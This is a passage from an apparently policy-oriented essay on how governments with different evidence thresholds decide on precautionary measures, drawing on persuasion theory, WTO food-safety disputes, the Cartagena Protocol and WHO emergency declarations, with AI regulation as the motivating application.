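When states with different thresholds each hold some of the evidence, as they might on a joint expert committee, they may have reason to misreport it. Li, Rosen and Suen, in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, studied a committee of two people who differ in how much they weigh wrongly accepting a proposal against wrongly rejecting it. If the committee combines their detailed reports, the member with the lower standard overstates the case for acceptance and the other understates it. They can therefore credibly share only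 coarse reports, such as yes or no votes. Even then, each member adjusts their own standard to offset the other's bias, so they disagree more often than their difference in preferences alone would explain. With a suitable voting rule, both members still do better by pooling what they know than by deciding alone. A committee of government experts that can agree only on "concerning" or "not concerning" may therefore be doing about as well as its members' interests allow.

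### Steering a decision by choosing the tests

A government can also steer another's decision without misreporting anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report every result honestly but chooses which investigation to run. After a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, even knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

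A could treat B the same way. Suppose 10 in every 100 new AI models have a dangerous capability, and B will restrict a model only if the chance is at least 20%. A perfect test would lead B to restrict 10 models. A test that flags all 10 dangerous models and 40 of the 90 harmless ones would lead B to restrict 50, because one in five flagged models is dangerous. B's decisions are correct given the evidence, but on average the test leaves B no better off than having no test.

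A state that opposes restrictions could prefer tests that dangerous models often pass. Such tests are less likely to persuade a cautious state. For a pass to lower A's estimate that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2%, the test would have to miss fewer than two of every ten dangerous models.

Even against a reluctant state like B, selective testing depends on B having no other evidence, so a second test of the 50 flagged models could undo most of A's advantage. Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that in their model of lobbying, an interest group commissions either a fully revealing study or none at all. They note that industry-funded studies nonetheless often favour the industry, and suggest this may be because the audience is not fully rational or the funders can distort the results. Governments probably face both problems, so the choice of tests matters as much as the honesty of the reports.

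### Could different thresholds be useful?

There is a good case for letting states keep different thresholds. If every state adopts the same threshold and it is badly wrong, they all make the same mistake. States that move early also produce evidence that others can use. American regulators cut the lead in petrol during the 1970s, and a national survey found that average lead levels in people's blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. Other governments could then see how much of the lead in people's bodies came from cars, which would have been hard to learn if no country had cut the lead in its petrol.

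Early action can also reveal what a measure costs. If A's experience showed that a restriction would cost B 50 instead of 100, B's threshold would fall to 10%, and B would join without a payment at a probability of 15%. In many disputes, evidence about costs may be more persuasive than another study of the danger.

The petrol example worked because each country's cars mostly poisoned its own people, so a country that acted could see the benefit. When the harm crosses borders and the measure needs both states, acting early costs A money and brings no visible protection. If the restricted work moves to B, B may become less willing to act, since it sees A's firms leaving and its own industry growing. The state that waits can also supply the evidence through serious harm to its own people. Much of the proof against thalidomide came from harm to children in countries that had allowed the drug.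 An AI accident might provide equally clear evidence, but its victims might not live in the country that took the risk.

Different thresholds are most useful when states can observe a measure's results without joining it. If one government requires developers to test their models before release, others can learn how long testing takes, what it costs and what it finds without restricting their own developers. If a limit fails unless every leading developer's government takes part, no state can usefully go first, so the states have to settle their differences before any of them has seen it work.

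## What did trade disputes over precaution decide about the burden of proof?

Trade tribunals have often had to decide whether one state had enough evidence to act alone, though never when several states should act together. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers government rules that protect people, animals and plants from contaminated food, pests and disease. A government that objects to another's food ban can take the case to a panel, and either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal.

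The agreement lets each government choose how much protection it wants, even if that exceeds international standards. In return, the government must base its measure on a risk assessment, which makes it harder to pass off help for local farmers as consumer protection.

### The ban on hormone-treated beef

American farmers have used growth hormones on cattle since the 1950s because treated animals grow faster on less feed. European consumers turned against hormones in the 1970s after reports that French veal producers had illegally used a synthetic oestrogen that some people linked to hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. The European Communities (EC), as the European Union was then known in trade law, began restricting hormones in 1981. From January 1989 it banned beef from cattle treated with any of six hormones used in the United States. The United States responded with 100% tariffs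 on about $93 million of European goods a year.

Many Americans thought the EU banned hormone-treated beef to keep out cheaper imports. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) reports that many European cattle producers supported the ban partly for that reason, though consumer groups also pressed for it. The tribunals did not have to decide which motive was stronger because, as Neven and Weiler point out in *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples*, the WTO agreement on health measures applies even when a measure neither discriminates nor protects an industry.

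The United States and Canada brought cases in 1996, and a panel ruled against the ban the next year. In early 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld that result but rejected much of the panel's reasoning.

### What the 1998 ruling decided

The panel had held that a government whose rule is stricter than the international standard must prove that the rule is justified. The Appellate Body reversed this, holding that the complaining government must first make a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if unanswered, before the defending government has to respond. It reasoned that a special burden on governments that depart from international standards would penalize them for choosing more protection. It still ruled against the ban because it found that the United States and Canada had made their case.

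For food, the agreement defines a risk assessment as an evaluation of the potential for harm from things like additives and toxins. The Appellate Body read "potential" as possibility, so a government need not calculate a probability. (The definition for pests and plant diseases is stricter and requires an evaluation of how likely they are to enter and spread.) A government can rely on an assessment by another country or an international body, and need not show that its legislators read it when they adopted the measure, but the assessment must reasonably support the measure.

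The Appellate Body also found no basis for requiring a minimum size of risk. Any risk that scientists can ascertain may count, however small. Purely theoretical doubt does not count, because scientists cannot show that a substance will never do harm. Norway, a third party in the case, explained that governments might want this freedom because one may aim for almost no deaths from a substance while another accepts one death per million people a year.

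The Appellate Body also noted that governments usually follow mainstream scientific opinion, but may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected scientists, especially when the risk is life-threatening. Otherwise a government would have to wait for the majority to change its mind, and might miss a real danger.

George Lucier, one of the panel's expert advisers, held a divergent view. He estimated that 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated beef. The panel had dismissed this as too small to be a scientifically identified risk. The Appellate Body noted that it could mean up to 371 cancers among the EC's 371 million people, though the figure should be about half that because the estimate was for women. The Appellate Body still gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not studied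 hormone residues in meat. A divergent view can therefore justify a measure if it comes from research on the risk in question, but a respected scientist's general estimate may not be enough.

The ban also failed for lack of specific evidence. Most studies of residues in meat found the hormones safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Others showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not examine the amounts left in beef. The EC had a better argument, that some farmers would misuse the hormones and inspectors would miss it. The Appellate Body agreed that this counts as a risk, since it affects the beef people actually eat, but the EC had not assessed it. Only one study addressed misuse systematically, and it set out a framework for analysis without investigating any actual cases.

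There was almost no evidence on melengestrol acetate, one of the synthetic hormones. The United States and Canada knew of assessments but declined to submit them because the material was confidential. The EC therefore lost on this hormone without being able to see its safety data. It might have had a better chance if it had defended that part of the ban as a provisional measure, but it had told the panel that it was not relying on the rule for such measures.

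The EC also claimed that precaution had become a general rule of international law, which would bind states whether or not a treaty mentioned it. The United States called it an approach rather than a principle, and Canada called it an emerging principle. The Appellate Body thought it unnecessary, and probably imprudent, to settle the matter. It held that the agreement already reflects precaution in several places, including the right to choose a high level of protection. It added that panels should remember that responsible governments are often cautious about irreversible harm, but ruled that precaution does not excuse a government from having a risk assessment.

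### Retaliation, a second ruling and a beef quota

The EC missed its May 1999 deadline to comply, so the United States and Canada asked the WTO for permission to retaliate. Arbitrators set the amount at the trade the exporters were losing to the ban, which was $116.8 million a year for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada. The United States had asked for $202 million. It put 100% tariffs on European foods such as Roquefort, truffles and Dijon mustard, but spared British goods because Britain supported lifting the ban. American imports of the targeted goods fell from about $130 million in the late 1990s to under $15 million in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service.

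The tariffs worked somewhat like a price for keeping the ban. Foreign farmers bear much of the cost of an import ban, so a government that counts only its own costs will restrict trade on weaker evidence than the two countries would choose together. Tariffs equal to the exporters' losses correct for this. The EC kept the ban, which suggests its leaders valued it at more than the sales lost to the tariffs, whether to protect health or to win votes.

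Meanwhile the EC commissioned 17 studies and replaced the ban in 2003. The new law permanently banned beef treated with one hormone, oestradiol-17β, which the EC's scientists considered carcinogenic, and provisionally banned beef treated with the other five. In 2004 the EC brought its own case, arguing that the tariffs should end because it had complied.

In 2008 a panel found that the new ban was still unlawful. In October the Appellate Body reversed that finding, partly because the panel had judged the science for itself instead of asking whether respectable science supported the EC's assessment. The panel had also consulted two experts who had helped write the international evaluations that the EC was disputing. But the Appellate Body lacked the facts to decide whether the new ban was lawful, and held that the tariffs could continue until a WTO proceeding found that the EC had complied.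 Böckenförde (2008), in *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, noted that all three governments declared victory, although both the ban and the sanctions remained.

In May 2009 the EC agreed to admit 20,000 tonnes a year of beef from untreated cattle duty-free, a quota that later rose to 45,000. In return, the United States agreed to lift its tariffs in stages, and it lifted the last of them in 2011. By 2016 the American government was threatening to bring them back because exporters in Australia, Uruguay and Argentina were filling most of the quota. In 2019 the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes of it for American beef, phased in over seven years.

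The two sides never agreed about the evidence. A 2007 review by the European Food Safety Authority concluded that eating more red meat was associated with some hormone-dependent cancers, but that nobody knew whether hormone residues contributed. After twenty years of tariffs and litigation had failed to end the ban, a few months of bargaining over beef imports produced a settlement in which the government that wanted more precaution in effect compensated the exporters who would lose by it.

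### Provisional measures and their four conditions

Article 5.7 of the agreement allows a government to act before it can complete a risk assessment. In a 1999 case about Japanese fruit imports, the WTO's Appellate Body divided the article into four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
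3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government must meet all four conditions of Article 5.7, so it can lose the article's protection through its conduct after adopting a measure. Japan wanted exporters to test their treatment against the codling moth, a fruit pest, separately on each variety of fruit. The United States argued that a treatment that worked on one variety of apple would work on the others. Japan had collected information, but not on whether varieties responded differently, which the panel thought relatively easy to find out. Japan lost, although one of the panel's experts thought the American assumption had no better scientific basis than the Japanese one.

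The third condition requires a government to look for evidence but not to find it, and allows more time when the evidence is harder to get. The EC's provisional ban on five hormones shows the weakness of this flexible standard. The EC adopted the ban in 2003, and the Congressional Research Service still described it as in force in 2017. Supporters can fairly reply that the evidence was still missing.

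Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, raised the opposite problem of a government that was entitled to take a provisional measure but then refuses to do the research. Under the four conditions, it loses the exemption, and the ordinary rule then requires evidence that nobody has. Its people may lose protection from a real danger because their officials neglected a study. That seems harsh, but otherwise governments could make any provisional measure permanent by never doing the research.

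### Insufficient evidence and mere uncertainty

If nobody has tested a newly discovered mushroom, the evidence is insufficient for a cook to tell whether it is poisonous. If a familiar mushroom is known to make about one eater in fifty ill, the evidence is sufficient to judge the risk, even though the cook cannot predict who will get ill.

This difference decided *Japan – Apples* in 2003. To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, Japan required American growers to inspect their orchards repeatedly, surround them with buffer zones and disinfect the fruit. Japan argued that, despite many studies, nobody knew how the disease had crossed oceans. It called this "unresolved uncertainty" and said Article 5.7 should cover it.

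The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, holding that scientific uncertainty and insufficient evidence "are not interchangeable". Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether in numbers or in words. A large body of research can still be insufficient if it has produced no reliable answer. But about 200 years of research on fire blight had produced one, and the panel's experts were confident that ripe apples without symptoms carried a negligible risk.

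A government can act under the ordinary rule despite uncertainty. Experts who put a danger between 3% and 15% are uncertain, but they have assessed it, and a cautious government could rely on their range. Japan's rules were a problem because they were clearly out of proportion to the risk the experts described.

The case also clarified how the burden of proof is divided. The United States had to make a prima facie case that Japan lacked sufficient evidence for its rules. Japan replied that unripe or damaged apples might be shipped by mistake and spread the disease. The panel accepted that such mistakes were a legitimate concern, but the Appellate Body held that Japan had to prove the danger they posed, because whoever asserts a fact must prove it. Japan could not show that an infected apple was likely to pass the disease to a tree.

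### Genetically modified crops

The EC approved no new genetically modified crops between 1999 and 2003, though it never formally announced a moratorium. According to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, five member states, the European Commission or both blocked approvals by acting or failing to act. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained, and a panel ruled on the case, *EC – Biotech*, in 2006.

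The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay, not as a health measure, so the EC did not have to support it with a risk assessment. But the agreement also requires governments to complete approval procedures without undue delay, so the EC had to decide on the products at issue, though it did not have to approve any of them. The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products, according to *GMO's, WTO and the EU*, an article on the European policy website Telos.

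Six member states had also imposed a total of nine bans on crops that the EC had already approved. The panel found all nine unlawful because none rested on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 could not justify them either, because there was enough evidence to assess the risks, and the EC's own scientific committees had done so. It is therefore hard for one part of a government to claim that evidence is insufficient when another part has already relied on it to assess the risks. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

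The ruling changed few minds in Europe. In 2015 the EU let its members ban farmers from growing these crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Governments that could not meet the standard of proof for a danger could then ban a crop without claiming it was dangerous.

### A treaty that favours the importing state

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, covers trade in living modified organisms such as seeds. Under the protocol, an importing state may make a decision about such an organism without scientific certainty about the extent of its possible harm to biodiversity. The state may also require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it.

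| | WTO: ordinary measure | WTO: provisional measure | Cartagena Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When a state may act** | A risk assessment reasonably supports the measure | Evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment, but the available information supports the measure | Even without scientific certainty about the extent of the harm |
| **Who must supply evidence first** | The complaining state | The state that took the measure, in *Japan – Apples* | The exporter, if the importing state asks |
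| **What must follow** | No fixed duty to review | The state must seek evidence and review the measure | The state must respond if an exporter asks for a review on the basis of new evidence |

The Cartagena Protocol makes it easier to refuse an import than Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement does. Unlike Article 5.7, it does not give the refusing state a general duty to look for better evidence. An exporter that wants the decision changed must supply the new evidence itself. This is reasonable when the exporter is a large seed company and the importer is a small government without laboratories.

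More than 170 parties have joined the protocol, but the United States, Canada and Argentina have not. The EC invoked it in *EC – Biotech*, but the panel declined to apply it because some countries, including the complainants, were not bound by it. The states that wanted a lower standard of proof had written one into the protocol, but they could not use it against the countries whose exports worried them.

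### Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

WTO disputes over beef and seeds make Europe look more cautious than the United States partly because the WTO hears only cases in which an exporter objects to a restriction, and American caution has often taken forms that no exporter would challenge. In 1999 American regulators advised blood banks to turn away donors who had spent six months or more in Britain during the mad cow epidemic, although nobody had shown that transfusions could spread the human form of the disease. British doctors reported the first probable case of transmission by transfusion in 2003.

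*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener, Michael Rogers, James Hammitt and Peter Sand, includes a more systematic comparison. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues listed nearly 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they recorded whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly, or the two were about equal. On average, they found no significant difference. Relative strictness shifted modestly towards Europe from about 1990, but the most common pattern for individual risks was no change in which side was stricter.

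The political scientist David Vogel gave a different account in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He argued that American health and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones from about 1960 to 1990, after which European rules became stricter. He attributed the reversal to public alarm in Europe after food scandals such as mad cow disease, growing opposition to regulation among American politicians, and changes in how officials on each side judged risks.

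The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A random sample weights obscure and famous risks equally, and recording only which side is stricter leaves out how much stricter it is. Vogel chose controversies that mattered to voters, which is better for explaining political conflict but worse for finding out whether one side is generally more cautious. If Vogel is right about the prominent cases, the sample suggests that they are unusual.

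Either account makes it hard to treat precaution as a fixed national trait. Vogel argues that the stricter and more lenient governments switched places within a generation, and in the sample, each was stricter than the other on some risks in the same year. A government's record on beef is therefore weak evidence of how much proof it will want before restricting something else.

### Does a strong precautionary principle forbid everything?

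Sunstein objected to strong precaution on the grounds that refusing a technology is risky too, and his objection applies to beef. Cattle raised without hormones need more feed, which takes more land, water and fertiliser to grow, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid the extra farmland as well as the hormones. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks, such as vivid or unfamiliar dangers, and overlook others, such as the loss of a benefit that nobody has yet enjoyed.

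One reply is to apply strong precaution only under certain conditions. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended choosing the option with the least bad worst case, the rule that Jeffrey thought too pessimistic for general use. Gardiner limited the rule to cases that meet three conditions, adapted from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that this option guarantees, and find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. He also required the outcomes to be realistic, which excludes far-fetched catastrophes.

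These conditions answer Sunstein's objection, because the principle doesn't apply to the many decisions that fail them. Hormone-treated beef probably fails the third, since a cancer risk of about one in a million is serious, but most people accept larger risks every day. For AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet, because a government that expects large economic or military gains from AI cares about those gains.

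Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers a reply that doesn't require decision-makers to be indifferent to gains. Steel treats each version of the principle as a rule that sets a precaution based on how serious the harm is and how good the evidence for it is. A version can recommend a precaution only if it would not also condemn that precaution. If two precautions pass this test, a government should take the less costly one. The agreement on food and plant measures similarly forbids a measure when a reasonably available alternative would give the same protection and restrict trade significantly less.

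A rule against anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe cannot justify any ban, because someone can always imagine the ban causing a catastrophe too. If the rule instead requires a plausible mechanism that scientists have studied, it may forbid the activity without also forbidding the ban. Governments can therefore use a strict rule only when the evidence for one danger is clearly better than the evidence for the other. Steel's reply works well for climate change, where nobody has described a plausible way for gradual cuts in emissions to cause a disaster on the same scale. It helps less when both sides can describe a credible catastrophe, and some governments would say this is true of restricting AI while a rival does not.

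### What carries over to joint action

The most useful idea in this body of law is the provisional measure, which lets a government act early but obliges it to look for better evidence and reconsider. It suits the evidence dilemma because it makes a mistaken rule less likely to become entrenched. The Appellate Body also accepted in 2008 that evidence which was once sufficient can become insufficient if new findings cast enough doubt on it, as often happens with safety tests of AI models. The hormone ban suggests that a provisional AI measure should have a fixed review date, since a "reasonable period" can last for decades.

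A government cannot assess a product's risk if the makers keep the evidence confidential and their own government will not release it. The EC faced this problem in the dispute over melengestrol acetate, and the law did little to help. The Cartagena Protocol handles this better by letting the importing state demand the assessment from the exporter.

The rest of the law is a poor model for joint action. The tribunals judge one government's measure, usually years after it was taken. They have also lost much of their authority since the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Even a working tribunal could do little for joint action, because a government can break these rules only by restricting trade, not by ignoring a danger. No panel has therefore had to decide how much evidence would oblige a state to act.

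## How does the World Health Organization declare an emergency before the evidence is complete?

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every state, require governments to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, and allow the head of WHO to declare an international emergency. Trade law limits what a government may do on weak evidence but never obliges it to warn its neighbours. Governments rewrote the Regulations in 2005 after SARS, a lung disease, had spread from southern China to more than 25 countries. The old version covered only a few named diseases, so it did not require China to report a new one, and Chinese officials kept quiet for months.

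### When a state must report an outbreak

Annex 2 of the Regulations sets the notification trigger. A state must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For any other outbreak that might matter abroad, including one with no known cause, health officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
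3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a state assesses a health event by answering four questions: whether its public health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Suppose several nurses in one hospital develop severe pneumonia and no test identifies the cause. Officials can answer yes to the first two questions, so they must report the cluster without knowing what the disease is or whether it will spread to other countries.

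The fourth question is about how other governments will react, rather than the disease itself. A government that wants to hide an outbreak because it fears travel bans therefore already has one of the two "yes" answers that would require it to report. The Regulations also make reporting less risky than it sounds, because WHO generally may not share a notification with other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease has crossed a border, or concluded that the country is unlikely to contain it.

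WHO also looks for outbreaks itself, and a state must answer its queries within 24 hours. WHO (2026) reported that its staff found 76 signals of possible Ebola in 23 countries and territories between 18 May and 28 August, and that investigators ruled out 70 of them. Checking a false alarm took only some laboratory tests and phone calls, so a false alarm rate of 92% was tolerable here, though it would not be for travel bans.

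Officials apply the four questions fairly consistently when the danger is clear. In 2009 Thomas Haustein and colleagues invited the reporting offices of 193 countries to judge ten invented events, and about three-quarters replied. Most offices would have reported six of the events, with agreement typically at 80%. They split almost evenly on the other four. Compared with an expert panel, the offices were better at identifying events that needed reporting than at ruling out those that did not.

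Unlike an invented outbreak, a real one can embarrass a government. WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice by the Wuhan health authorities, and asked China for details the next day. China replied on 3 January, after the deadline for a reply had passed.

### Who decides that there is an emergency

WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The words "risk" and "potentially" make this a low standard of proof, since nobody has to show that the disease has spread internationally or will.

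Before declaring an emergency, the Director-General must consult the affected state and consider its information, the Annex 2 questions and the scientific evidence. An Emergency Committee of outside experts gives advice, which the Director-General can reject. If the state still disagrees after 48 hours, the Director-General can declare the emergency once the committee has given its views. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which are not binding and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

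In May 2026 WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applied each part of the definition. The event was extraordinary because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many of the 246 suspected cases were real and that others had gone undetected, and because this species of the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. Ebola had also crossed a border, as two travellers from the DRC with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours. The affected countries needed international help to establish how far the outbreak had spread and to control it.

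Tedros treated uncertainty about the size of the outbreak as a reason to act. He was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met two days later and agreed.

### The same definition, different decisions

By 2024 WHO had declared eight emergencies. The table lists some of those declarations, and some refusals to declare one, with the evidence WHO had at the time.

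| Outbreak and date | Evidence on the day | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 25 April 2009 | About 25 confirmed cases in Mexico and the United States, and 59 pneumonia deaths in Mexico City under investigation | Declared |
| Ebola in West Africa, 8 August 2014 | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths in four countries | Declared |
| Ebola in the DRC, 17 October 2018 | About 220 cases in one country | Not declared |
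| Ebola in the DRC, 14 June 2019 | More than 2,000 cases, three of them in Uganda | Not declared |
| Ebola in the DRC, 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 cases, including one in the city of Goma | Declared |
| COVID-19, 23 January 2020 | Nearly 600 confirmed cases, almost all in China | Not declared |
| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 confirmed cases, 83 of them outside China | Declared |
| Mpox, 23 July 2022 | More than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, and five deaths | Declared against the committee's majority |
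| Ebola in the DRC and Uganda, 17 May 2026 | Ten confirmed and 246 suspected cases | Declared before the committee met |

Case counts alone do not explain the decisions. In 2020, Lucia Mullen and colleagues reviewed the Emergency Committees' public statements and found that the committees had applied the three-part definition inconsistently.

WHO's declaration of an H1N1 emergency in April 2009 looks reasonable on what it knew then, though critics called it premature because the disease turned out to be mild for most people. Researchers later estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used fewer than a tenth of them. The purchases owed more to WHO's separate six-step scale of pandemic phases, which measured how widely a virus had spread but not how ill it made people. Some governments' vaccine contracts took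 effect when WHO announced the top phase in June. Harvey Fineberg, who had criticised the American vaccination programme of 1976, led the official review, which found no evidence of malfeasance at WHO but concluded that the phases were needlessly complex.

The West African Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, became public in Guinea in March 2014. In June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said it was out of control, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents in which officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries and damage their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking called the delays unjustifiable.

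In October 2018, and again in April and June 2019, the committee advised against declaring an emergency over the Ebola outbreak in the DRC. By June the disease had spread to Uganda, where three people had fallen ill. The acting chair explained that a declaration would bring little benefit and could do harm, because other countries might respond by restricting travel and trade.

That may have been a sensible judgment, but the definition of an emergency does not include the side effects of declaring one. The committee had done what Jeffrey warned scientists against by letting its view of the consequences influence its verdict on the facts. Governments reading the verdict could not easily tell whether the experts doubted the danger or feared the reaction to it.

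On 22 and 23 January 2020 the committee was split over COVID-19, and Tedros held off declaring an emergency. In the following week confirmed cases rose about thirteenfold and the virus passed between people in three countries outside China. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, later concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. That week's delay mattered less than governments' slow response afterwards. Most did little in February, and many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force.

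In July 2022, nine members of the WHO's emergency committee opposed declaring mpox an emergency and six supported it. Opponents thought it did not qualify because it was rarely severe and was concentrated among men who have sex with men. Tedros, the WHO's director-general, declared an emergency anyway, noting that the disease had spread quickly by routes that scientists understood poorly. Cases fell from August, after vaccination and changes in behaviour, so the outcome does not show who was right.

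WHO declared no new emergency in 2025. That September, it ended its second mpox emergency, which it had declared in 2024 over a different strain from the first. The 2026 Ebola emergency is still in force. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in the DRC by 2 December.

An early emergency declaration gives responders more time, but that helps only if they have the means to act. WHO declared an emergency much earlier in the 2026 epidemic than it had in 2019, during the previous one, yet the 2026 epidemic is already more than three times as large. In 2018 to 2020 responders had a vaccine and gave it to some 300,000 people, but nobody knows whether it works against the Bundibugyo virus, which is causing the current epidemic. Armed conflict has also kept health workers from tracing enough contacts.

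### What states did after the alarm

WHO advised in May 2026 that no country should close its borders, because such measures "have no basis in science". It also warned that bans push travellers to unmonitored crossings and slow the response. Governments with the same assessment responded very differently. The United States barred non-citizens who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. According to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026), Canada, Jordan and Bahrain also suspended entry, Thailand imposed a 21-day quarantine, and the European Union declined to screen arrivals.

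The United States then urged others to match its caution, formally asking European governments on 1 June to restrict travel before the football World Cup, according to The Straits Times' *US urges Ebola travel bans amid World Cup* (2026). A European Commission spokesperson answered that the risk to people in Europe was very low, exit screening in the affected region was sufficient, and there was no evidence for doing more.

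The threshold rule helps explain this disagreement. The United States was about to host millions of visitors, so an imported case could have harmed it more than usual. A ban did it little harm, since most of the burden fell on Africans. European officials thought exit screening already removed most of the risk, so a further measure would achieve little.

Each side had a point. Ebola can incubate for 21 days, and a temperature check at the airport misses an infected person who feels well. But people pass it on only once they have symptoms, mostly through direct contact with body fluids, so a well-equipped hospital can usually contain a case. By 26 August, doctors in the EU had confirmed one case, in France, and had treated two patients diagnosed in the DRC.

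The American rule was also odd as a health measure, because citizens carry the virus as easily as foreigners. At first the government only routed returning Americans through selected airports. In July it put recent travellers from the DRC on a "do-not-board" list until they had spent 21 days in a third country, which made the rule more consistent but much harder on Americans.

WHO's phrase about science is too strong as a general claim. The research group EPIcx Lab concludes that in most contexts travel restrictions only delay spread, but that governments can use the delay to prepare. In 2020 New Zealand closed its border and kept COVID-19 rare until most people had been vaccinated. A travel ban is more useful when a vaccine is coming and the country has few routes in.

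### The duty to give reasons

Article 43 of the Regulations lets a state go further than WHO recommends if its measure rests on scientific principles and evidence. The measure must also restrict travel no more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect people equally well. A state that refuses entry to travellers for more than 24 hours must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its public health rationale. WHO can ask the state to reconsider.

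This resembles the trade rules on food, except that here a state must give reasons for its measure without waiting for a complaint. The trade rules, however, were backed by tribunals and tariffs. Under the Regulations, an injured state can ask for consultations, but it can go to arbitration only if the other state agrees.

Compliance has been poor. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare found that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded WHO's advice during the West African Ebola epidemic, 43 of them by barring foreigners who had recently visited a badly affected country. Exceeding the advice does not in itself breach Article 43, but failing to report the extra measures does. In February 2020 Roojin Habibi and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet* that at least two-thirds of the countries restricting travel over COVID-19 had not reported their measures to WHO. These counts come from two emergencies, and I know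 of no comparable figure for 2026.

The burden of travel restrictions falls largely on the states that report outbreaks. Tedros visited Kampala in June 2026 and asked governments to reconsider their restrictions because Uganda was reporting openly, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Uganda had 20 confirmed cases in all and found no new ones after 16 July. The Dutch airline KLM had cancelled its flights to Uganda because other countries' rules applied to its crews. The bans also covered South Sudan, which still had no confirmed case in late August.

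### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

After COVID-19, governments amended the Regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The changes took effect in September 2025. To qualify, an outbreak must already be an emergency of international concern and come from a communicable disease. It must also be doing three things, or be at high risk of doing them: spreading widely within several states, overwhelming health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. And it must require rapid and fair international action involving the whole of government. In May 2026, Tedros judged that Ebola did not meet this test.

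The amendments also created a financing mechanism and a committee of states to oversee implementation, as Health Policy Watch reported. Governments rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events below the emergency level, so the amendments added a step only at the top of the scale, where the evidence is strongest.

The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and its officials said they threatened American sovereignty, although the recommendations remain voluntary. The United States then left WHO in January 2026. It is unclear whether the older version of the Regulations still binds the country, so Article 43 may not have applied to its travel ban.

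The withdrawal also had practical effects, since the United States had been WHO's largest contributor. It had also cancelled about 80% of its foreign aid agency's global health awards. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) argues that American officials heard of the Ebola outbreak only after it had crossed a border because they had lost the local health workers these awards paid for. American officials reply that they have pledged over $200 million to the affected countries, more than any other donor.

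The Director-General alone decides whether to declare an emergency, so WHO could declare one in May without the United States. Funding the response is harder without US support.

### Should the alarm have more settings?

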